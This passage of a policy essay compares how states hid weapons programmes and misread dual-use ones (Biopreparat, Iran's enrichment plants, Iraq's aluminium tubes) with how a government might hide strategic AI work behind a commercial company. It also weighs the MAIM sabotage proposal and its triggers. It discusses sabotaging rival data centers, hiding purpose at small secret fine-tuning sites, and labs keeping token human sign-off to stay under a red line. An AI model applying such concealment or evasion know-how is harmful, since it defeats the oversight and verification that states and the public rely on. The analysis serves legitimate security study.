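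Christopher Davis, who worked for British defence intelligence, gives the highest estimate of Biopreparat's size. In *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), he counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, gives figures of about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities in his testimony to the US Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998). Davis's count includes workshops and garages, which may explain part of the difference.

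Outsiders did not know where all of Biopreparat's work was happening. Smithson (2025) writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that many weapons scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. But Davis said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the Soviet Union openly presented the main institutes as part of a campaign to modernise its biology. Biopreparat is therefore a mixed case, because the government hid some buildings entirely and hid only the purpose of others.

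Biopreparat also hid its purpose from many of the people who worked there. Smithson describes several levels of access. New scientists took what looked like ordinary research jobs, and those who advanced were first told that they were developing defences against American weapons. They learned that the work was offensive only at the next level, and few ever saw the whole programme. Urban (1993) reports in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* that Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, said nobody had told him directly why it existed. He worked it out from top-secret documents, and learned that the work violated a treaty only after he defected. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the highest-level decisions, those of the Politburo, the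 Central Committee and the General Staff.

### What the West suspected

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts suspected a leak from a military compound in the city. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved stocks of a biological weapon but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

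Scientists also had doubts, some of them about purpose. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount that some thought the anthrax could have escaped from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, found the meat explanation plausible until Russia let his team investigate in 1992. The team's 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site. But Meselson estimated that at most a gram had leaked, an amount consistent with defensive research, while American analysts insisted that it must have been pounds.

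The outbreak drew attention to a military site that American agencies had long suspected, but revealed much less about Biopreparat's supposedly civilian institutes. Davis told Frontline that by the mid-to-late 1980s British intelligence firmly believed the Soviet Union had a large secret programme, but could not substantiate this. American agencies had reached similar conclusions, partly by studying Soviet scientific papers. Douglas MacEachin, who worked on arms control at the CIA, later said that these estimates had little credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times". Yet Wampler and Blanton note that the American accusations of the 1980s understated the problem.

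Western governments also had reasons not to look harder. Davis argues that after the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, these governments cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and came to believe that such weapons didn't work.

### The defectors

Pasechnik defected to Britain in the autumn of 1989, sixteen years after the Soviet government created Biopreparat. According to Davis, the British already knew the programme's outline, but Pasechnik supplied the details they lacked, including that much of it was strategic, meaning it could decide the outcome of a war. In April 1990 the British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet foreign ministry.

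A joint team visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. At one of them, Davis entered a steel chamber whose heavy inner door was badly dented, as if by explosions. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it didn't fit. They also said the light was broken, and one of them grabbed Davis's wrist to stop the team from using a torch. The inspectors didn't believe these explanations, but they couldn't force the Soviet government to give better ones.

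Some of Biopreparat's work was easier to explain. Alibek testified that the Soviet Union had a legitimate reason to study the smallpox genome, because the World Health Organization planned to destroy the last samples of the virus. The same research also supported the weapons programme. This part of Biopreparat most resembles frontier AI development, where commercial and strategic work may be identical.

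President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Alibek defected to the United States the same year and described the programme's scale and weapons in much more detail. Some American officials didn't believe him at first. One scientist at his debriefing dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy", according to Smithson.

The cover therefore held for about sixteen years against intelligence services that were already suspicious, and it remained the official position for almost two decades. It survived a fatal accident and an inspection. But the Soviet police state was unusually good at keeping secrets. The KGB spied on the scientists constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad.

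### Natanz and Fordow

Iran tried to hide two uranium enrichment plants, but both were exposed before they had enriched any uranium. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a large plant under construction near Natanz. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the Fordow plant only days earlier, probably because it had learned that foreign intelligence services knew about it.

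Fordow's capacity was suspicious even apart from its secrecy. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and each one of the type Iran was using could do about one separative work unit a year. The plant would have supplied about 2% of the 146,000 units that a large power reactor needs annually. But it could have turned reactor fuel into enough highly enriched uranium for about two weapons a year, at 1,390 units each.

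Natanz was much larger and could plausibly have been meant for reactor fuel. Iran said it was, and argued that the rules then in force hadn't yet required it to report the plant. It let inspectors in, and the dispute moved from whether the plant existed to what it was for. Natanz then operated for most of the next two decades, despite sabotage, until Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. The United States also bombed Fordow that month.

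Foreign governments needed several years to expose the Iranian plants and sixteen to get solid evidence about Biopreparat. That suggests intent is easier to hide, but three cases is a small sample, and anything that was never discovered is missing from the record. The plants were also harder to hide than a small data center would be, since Iran had to excavate large halls for them.

### What protects a hidden site and an open one

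Iraq is a more direct comparison because it used both kinds of concealment in the same war. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its biological weapons programme produced germ agents at Al Hakam, a guarded complex in the desert, and at Al Daura, a civilian plant that had made animal vaccines. American analysts looked for targets with features such as fences, guard towers and air defences. They failed to identify Al Hakam as a weapons site. They knew about Al Daura, but it had little security and still looked like a civilian plant. According to Smithson, both sites escaped the bombing, but a baby milk factory with no part in the programme was bombed.

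A hidden site is safe from attack only until someone finds it. After that, its secrecy becomes an argument for attacking it, as it was for Fordow. A government that attacks an undeclared data center under a mountain also doesn't have to justify cutting off a service the public uses, such as a popular chatbot.

A rival knows where an open site is and can strike whenever it likes, but it lacks proof of the site's purpose that would persuade its own public and allies, and perhaps its own officials. If the company is a real business, an attack would also harm customers and investors, some of them probably in the attacker's own country. These deterrents are weakest against a rival that doesn't care about justification, or one so frightened that it would rather hit an innocent company than take the risk. A government that expected such a rival would have more reason to hide its site.

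Hidden intent is also harder to prove than a hidden building. A photograph can prove that a building exists, but evidence of intent usually comes from a person, whom the accused government can call a liar. The British believed Pasechnik, a senior insider, but Moscow admitted that he was right only after more than two years and a change of government.

### The price of a cover

A hidden site earns no revenue, and at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, running 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about $175 million. A large state can easily afford that, so the risk of discovery is probably a greater obstacle than the cost.

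A commercial business used as cover can fund itself, but serving customers uses chips, and investors expect to see accounts. The company also has to compete for staff, many of them foreign, who can leave for a rival or talk to a journalist. Biopreparat faced little of this pressure. Pasechnik told Urban that its secrecy made it inefficient and that it would do badly in a civilian market. A frontier AI company that divided its researchers into sealed groups might fall behind competitors whose researchers can talk to one another.

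How much secrecy a cover requires depends on how many people must know the purpose. If each person who knows a secret has the same small chance r of revealing it in any year, the probability of at least one leak among n people over t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rnt)

If 10,000 of Biopreparat's staff knew they were working on weapons, one senior defector in sixteen years means one leak per 160,000 person-years. Employees of an AI company can travel and resign freely. If that makes them a hundred times as likely to talk, the rate is one leak per 1,600 person-years. At that rate, the chance of a leak within five years is about 96% if 1,000 employees know the work's real purpose, and about 3% if only ten do.

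These rates are guesses, but the number of people who know matters so much that the conclusion would hold even if the rates were far off. Biopreparat could not limit its secret to ten people because it needed people to build the test chambers and work with the germs, and many of them could see what the work was for. Most engineers at an AI company used as cover would see no sign of the hidden purpose in their work.

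If the government hasn't decided what it wants, even those ten people have nothing to reveal. That can change quickly. Al Daura, in Iraq, was a vaccine plant until 1990, when the official in charge of the country's weapons programme ordered it to make botulinum toxin.

### When each is easier

Hiding a facility is easier when the work needs few chips. A government that wants to test a new algorithm or fine-tune an existing model can do it with a cluster that satellites are unlikely to find, so it has little need for a cover story. Hiding a facility becomes much harder above about 10,000 H100s, and would be harder still if governments began tracking chips from the factory. It also makes more sense to hide the facility when the work would look suspicious to any visitor, as some of Biopreparat's did.

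Hiding intent is easier than hiding a facility when the work needs a great deal of computing and looks the same as commercial development. This is true of frontier pre-training and probably of automated AI research. The cover is strongest when the business is real, few people know the purpose, and a rival needs public proof before it will act. It weakens if the government needs many people to do something no customer would want, such as spending months practicing how to coerce another state.

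A government could hide both its intent and a facility. It could let a company pre-train a model in public, then adapt a copy at a small secret site. DeepSeek used only 512 chips to turn V3 into R1, though it did so openly. Satellites would probably miss a site that small. Foreign spies might hear about it from the people who worked there, but there could be very few of them.

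## What has happened when states misread a dual-use programme?

Governments that can't tell what a programme is for have sometimes attacked harmless programmes or overlooked dangerous ones. American analysts made both mistakes about Iraq within twelve years. Investigators questioned Iraqi officials and read their files after the 2003 invasion, so outsiders can follow the reasoning in unusual detail. An ambiguous programme can also lead to war without any misjudgement, because a state can have reason to attack a rival whose intentions it understands perfectly.

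### Why rational governments fight

Both sides lose something in a war, so two governments that knew how it would end could agree on similar terms without fighting. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Any division of it that gives that state between 50% and 70% is better for both than a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fail to reach such a bargain, and gives two main answers.

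One problem is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they can often get a better deal by exaggerating or hiding them. They can't easily settle this by talking, because a state that explains how it would win a war helps its enemy prepare.

The other is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to whoever controls it for a year. Both value each future year 10% less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on, and a war would do each state harm equal to 2.

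If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 10, minus 2, which is 5. If it waits, a later war would be worth only 1 to it, so the rising state can demand 90% of the prize every year and leave it the rest. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state ends up with only 1.9. It does better by attacking. In general, Fearon shows that it will attack if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

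where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year (0.9 in the example).

Both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining state 60%. The declining state would get 6 instead of 5, and the rising state would get 4 instead of 1. But both know that the rising state could break the deal next year. Neither has misread the other. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

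Inspectors can reduce the information problem by counting centrifuges or chips, but they can't make a government keep its promises once it becomes more powerful. Fearon suggests that a rising state might instead hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, which would remove the reason for attacking it. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that explanations based on information often account poorly for long wars.

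### When a rival can arm unseen

Fearon's example takes the change in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. A nuclear programme costs money now and produces a weapon years later. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready. The government expects the rival to carry out the threat, so it doesn't invest, and peace holds however large the shift would have been.

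This changes when the investment might escape notice. A government may then be tempted to arm secretly and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and its target may turn out to have no programme. Better observation would prevent such a war by letting the rival see a broken promise in time to respond, although it still wouldn't make anyone's promises binding.

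A simplified version of the rival's decision shows how little evidence it may need. Suppose it thinks there is a probability m that the other state is secretly arming, that it would lose L if the other state succeeded, and that a preventive war would cost K. It gains by attacking if

mL > K

According to Debs and Monteiro's *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Washington expected a war against Iraq to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein. If deterrence would cost a hundred times as much as war, a 1% chance of a secret programme is enough to justify war on cost grounds. Debs and Monteiro connect this reasoning to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States should treat unlikely disasters as certain.

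The same reasoning explains why the United States didn't attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons, so K was high. The United States already had few options there, so a North Korean bomb would have changed less and L was lower.

The political scientist David Lake disagrees that rational calculation can explain the Iraq war. He argues that information and commitment problems exist everywhere, and that the decisive causes were self-deception and bias on both sides. Debs and Monteiro reply that the problems vary in severity and were unusually severe in Iraq after 2001. Both arguments can be partly right, because a government may respond sensibly to its estimates of m, L and K even if it formed those estimates badly. American analysts had a history of getting m wrong in the other direction in Iraq.

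### Iraq before 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why later intelligence on Iraq had failed, and its *Case Study* (2005) traces that failure back to this underestimate.

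The analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons, some of which it had made at a civilian vaccine plant. Before the war they thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of germ agents. It had made 30,165 litres and armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. Iraq admitted this only in 1995, after inspectors confronted it with records of suspicious imports and after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industry, defected.

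Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Analysts had no firm evidence that its nuclear work had resumed, but they knew how wrong they had been before. In 2002 some worried that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991", and that fear helped to produce a false alarm about Iraq's nuclear work.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide, the same width as Iraq's Nasser 81 artillery rocket. The CIA thought they were probably rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, but the Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for the rockets.

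| Feature | Why the CIA and others saw centrifuges | Evidence for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suitable for rotors, and supposedly unusual in rockets | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared that it did too |
| Size | Similar to some old centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes in Iraq's own rockets in 1996 |
| Precision | Seemed excessive for a rocket | Less exact than Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much |
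| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

Centrifuge experts agreed that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, though badly. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce material for one weapon a year. The design Iraq had built with German help before 1991 was four or five times as effective. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country seeking a bomb had ever operated.

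A CIA contractor then spun some of the tubes to see if they were strong enough. Its initial results, in January 2003, suggested that they weren't. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractor supplied a correction, which the Energy Department rejected. A former senior official told the WMD Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline".

The rocket question was much easier to answer. Army analysts, the government's recognised experts on conventional weapons, said the tubes' walls were too thick for rockets. They didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, which the Energy Department had circulated within the government in August 2001. Iraq had copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

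In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said publicly that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), which cites The New York Times, her staff had heard months earlier that the Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for small rockets.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment, concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. Most agencies regarded the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy as compelling evidence of this. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about both the tubes and the programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, citing other evidence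 such as attempts to buy magnets and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

The Niger report rested on forged documents. IAEA inspectors found in them misspelled words, wrong official titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Energy Department analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

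The department's engineers correctly identified the most important piece of evidence, yet the department joined others in reaching the wrong conclusion. A correct technical judgement about one component doesn't establish what a whole programme is for.

### When every fact fits the theory

Iraq said openly that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. The CIA called this a cover story, and some analysts even counted it as evidence that the tubes were for a nuclear programme. But an innocent Iraq would have said the same thing, so the statement wasn't evidence of a weapons programme. The WMD Commission found that the nuclear theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

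The commission's account of the mobile laboratories shows the same habit. From January 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer living in Germany, code-named Curveball, described trucks that produced germ weapons. German intelligence passed on his account, and the American Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to check whether he was reliable. Satellite images showed a wall across the path the trucks were supposed to have used. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that Iraq had built the wall to fool them.

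Other sources seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but American agencies had already judged one of them to be a fabricator. That source's report still went into the October 2002 estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, which the CIA called probable germ factories. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

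Analysts also misread satellite images. They concluded in the estimate that Iraq had added much of its supposed chemical stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes in the previous year, partly because images showed busy traffic at ammunition depots. American agencies had more than doubled their imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how large the increase was. Some of the apparent new activity was probably ordinary maintenance photographed more often. Agencies that begin watching AI data centers more closely could make the same mistake if they don't correct for how often they look.

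### What Saddam Hussein was hiding

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks soon after the Gulf War. The aluminium tubes were for rockets. They were unusually precise because engineers wanted more accurate rockets, faced impossible demands from the head of the weapons industry and tightened the specifications so that nobody could blame them. Iraq also had 500 tonnes of wider aluminium shafts that would have made better rotors, and it was using them in rocket production.

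Some of Iraq's behaviour did not fit the rocket explanation. In the months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. The WMD Commission reports that the Iraq Survey Group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. An analyst abroad would have found those reasons hard to guess.

The survey group's *Regime Strategic Intent* describes Saddam's incompatible aims. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required proving that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran, his main enemy, to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. He believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred American forces from advancing on Baghdad in 1991. So he obstructed inspectors even when they would have found nothing. Only a handful of people knew about the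 decision to destroy the stocks. When he told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, some still thought he was keeping a reserve.

The group also concluded that Saddam meant to restore some of these weapons once sanctions ended. He had no written plan or team of planners, so this conclusion relied on remarks that his lieutenants remembered. Some of this evidence came from prisoners who feared prosecution and had reasons to blame an absent leader. But if the conclusion is right, American analysts were wrong about Iraq's activity and partly right about its intent. That intent was mainly Saddam's own, and acting on it depended on the end of sanctions, which hadn't happened.

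Saddam's bluff illustrates Fearon's information problem, since he had a reason to hide his weakness. An honest state with an AI project could face a similar choice, because it might want a rival to believe that its models are too dangerous to challenge and also want inspectors to certify that they are harmless.

### What the commission blamed

The WMD Commission accepted that analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, given its history of using and concealing such weapons, but faulted them for turning the suspicion into a presumption and then demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. In twelve years no agency produced an assessment of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks. A few human sources said that he had no weapons, and one explained that Saddam would never admit it because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

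The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used the intelligence. The Energy Department analyst's remark suggests that some people adjusted their views without being told to. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also thought American intelligence on weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea was not much better.

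### A factory in Sudan

A government can also misjudge a site because of a single chemical test. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The CIA had a soil sample from near the plant that reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. US officials said at first that they knew of no commercial products from the factory, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines.

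The owner hired a chemist who tested other samples and found no EMPTA. Critics argued that EMPTA might have legitimate uses and that one sample couldn't show who had made it or why. Even if the CIA's result was correct, it showed only that EMPTA had been near the building. Clinton administration officials defended the strike, but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had confirmed the CIA's assessment.

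### Iran

In Iran the activity was real, and the dispute was mostly about what its leaders had decided. Successive official assessments kept the two apart.

| Assessment | Activity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, November 2007 | Iran halted weapons design and secret enrichment work in autumn 2003 | Iran was at least keeping the option open, but analysts didn't know if it currently intended to build a weapon |
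| IAEA, December 2015 | A coordinated effort before the end of 2003, some work later, and no credible sign of any after 2009 | No finding |
| US assessment, March 2025 | Iran was not building a weapon, but had more enriched uranium than any other state without one | The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme |

The 2007 estimate's definition of a "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb. Readers who missed the definition could easily take the estimate as more reassuring than it was.

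By May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. Israel attacked on 13 June, saying that Iran had recently taken secret steps towards a weapon. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

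This was less clearly a false alarm than Iraq in 2003. An Israeli leader could have accepted the American view that Khamenei had not decided to build a weapon and still have attacked, because the stockpile would leave little time to respond if he later did. Better intelligence about Khamenei's wishes would not have solved this commitment problem.

In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued against such an attack. They thought a limited strike would be costly and unlikely to end the programme, and that an Iranian bomb would change relatively little because American and Israeli nuclear forces could deter its use. The aftermath partly supports their warning. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer check the stockpile. By their theory, losing this information makes another war more likely.

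The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Days earlier, President Trump had warned of Iranian missiles that could reach the United States. American intelligence did not expect Iran to have such missiles before 2035, and then only if it chose to build them. The public case for war again treated Iran's option to build weapons as a decision to build them.

### Ambiguity before advanced AI

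In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), six researchers consider how a race for artificial general intelligence could lead to conflict. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before such a system arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer if governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs.

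Kreps also expects the finished technology to help governments avoid crises that begin with a misunderstanding, because they could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction. Kreps acknowledges that such systems could make errors or reinforce their users' assumptions, and that a state that discloses its work may fall behind one that doesn't.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because competing developers cut corners on safety. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps put full general intelligence 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it.

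Kreps's argument is mainly about information, and the Iraq case only partly supports it. Better inspections might have prevented the Iraq war, but the Energy Department had already circulated the rocket's dimensions within the government, and the Army's rocket analysts still didn't know them. The signs Kreps lists would also reveal much more about activity and capability than about purpose.

Clarity helps even less with the commitment problem. If two governments could both see that one would soon gain a lasting advantage, the other would have a stronger reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's two problems to AI and treats commitment as the more serious. The reassuring result in Debs and Monteiro's model may not carry over to AI either, because it depends on a government deciding to arm and a rival deterring that decision. Commercial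 AI progress is more like economic growth, since companies would continue it for their customers even if no government had a strategic purpose.

How far states would go depends on what they think they stand to lose. Fearon argues in the 2025 collection that advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, which would make the loss smaller than many people fear. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they may attack even if the rival could never have done so.

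The harm a state risks by acting matters as much. China and the United States could do each other terrible harm, so open war between them looks more like the North Korean case than the Iraqi one. Covert sabotage might seem much less risky, especially if the victim can't prove who did it. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's success at 1,000 and the harm from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 5. It gains by acting if it thinks the probability of a strategic purpose is above 0.5%.

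An ordinary company would have trouble bringing the government's estimate below that threshold. If the government starts with a 10% probability that a project is strategic, reassuring evidence would have to be about 22 times as common among commercial projects as among strategic ones to lower the estimate to 0.5%. A strategic project with good commercial cover would produce most of the same evidence.

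## Should a threat be triggered by activity, capability or purpose?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project must choose whether to act on the rival's work (activity), the abilities of its models (capability) or the aims of its leaders (purpose). Commercial cover hides only the leaders' aims, so how well it protects a project depends on which trigger the government chooses. The MAIM proposal refers to all three.

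### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which sets out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of it. They therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not the state would keep control of the system.

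They could probably do so, because frontier AI depends on large data centers that other states can find and damage. If every government knows this, none should expect to get away with a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it isn't clear whether this is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM replied that states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, and should try to keep their projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

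The responses form a ladder. A government would start by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers, then attack them physically, and finally widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a ladder gives the rival several chances to back down. It also lets a government try mild measures when it doesn't know whether they will be enough.

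Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centers far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also want states to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. This is difficult because a destabilizing project might be hidden in a data center that also runs consumer services.

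Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a red line is automated AI research, or intelligence recursion, which is an activity. They count only "fully autonomous" work, not research in which AI helps people. The original paper's appendix also lists dangerous capabilities, such as highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. Its abstract describes sabotage as the response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which sounds like a purpose.

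### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Example | What the rival must find out | Does commercial cover defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A plan to dominate other states | What the government wants | Yes |
| Capability | Expert-level virology | What the best model can do, even if it isn't on sale | Only if the company keeps its best model to itself |
| Activity | Fully automated AI research | What the chips and staff are doing | No, if the activity is visible |

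A purpose trigger sounds the fairest because it would spare companies that only want to sell software, but it fails if nobody can see the purpose. It also rewards concealment, since a government that wanted dominance would have good reason to work through an ordinary company. The dispute over Iran's rockets, where the rule depended on what Iran had designed them to do, shows how long governments can argue about such wording.

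A capability trigger would cover dangerous abilities that nobody planned, such as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. But a rival can test only the models a developer releases, and even the developer's own tests can miss abilities or be run before further training adds them. By the time a rival is sure the capability exists, the developer has a finished model and can copy it.

An activity trigger fits the premises of MAIM best. If superintelligence endangers other states whether or not its owner can control it, the owner's motives hardly matter. A company that automated its research purely for profit would still end up with a superintelligent system, which its government could take over later. By MAIM's reasoning, a state that sabotaged the company would be right about the danger even though it had misjudged the company's purpose.

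A threat triggered by activity therefore still applies when the purpose is hidden, but it also applies to companies that plan the same activity openly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that AI systems might soon be able to design, build and train better successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). To reassure a rival, a company planning such work would have to give up part of its business plan, because proving that it is an ordinary business wouldn't be enough.

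### How much research AI already does

The recursion trigger is hard to apply because, in late 2026, AI labs have automated only part of their research. The table lists several points at which a rival could set the threshold.

| Possible line | Position in late 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | More than 80% at Anthropic, more than 75% at Google | Yes |
| Thousands of AI agents work at once | About 30,000 on Anthropic's internal platform | Yes |
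| AI doubles the pace of progress | Roughly double at Anthropic | About now |
| AI leads most of the research | 26% at Anthropic | No |
| AI does all the research without people | People still set priorities and judge results | No |

The Anthropic code figure comes from The Decoder, which also reports that the company's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Google figure comes from Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI systems that improve themselves, which adds that only 11.9% of code changes at Google went through with little human involvement. AI can therefore write most of a company's code while people still direct most of the work.

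Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that Anthropic uses "leading research" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises a letter that the British AI Security Institute (AISI) sent the prime minister in November. According to the letter, Claude's 26% share had been below 1% in February. OpenAI's researchers each direct almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each day they work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours.

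The evaluation group METR estimates that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), this estimate is the main reason several well-known forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028.

Other evidence suggests that full automation is further away. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as a published human method they had never seen. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Inventing a method requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing, which AISI's *Technical primer* identifies as something people still do. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026).

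### Where a line could fall

Hendrycks has described the red line as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Anthropic already runs a fleet of that size, although some of the agents may have other jobs. The only clear difference between its present work and the red line is that its research is not fully automated. A foreign analyst would have to determine whether the company's staff still made the important decisions, but a data center looks the same from outside either way. A lab that wanted to stay just short of the line could keep a few people to approve whatever the models proposed.

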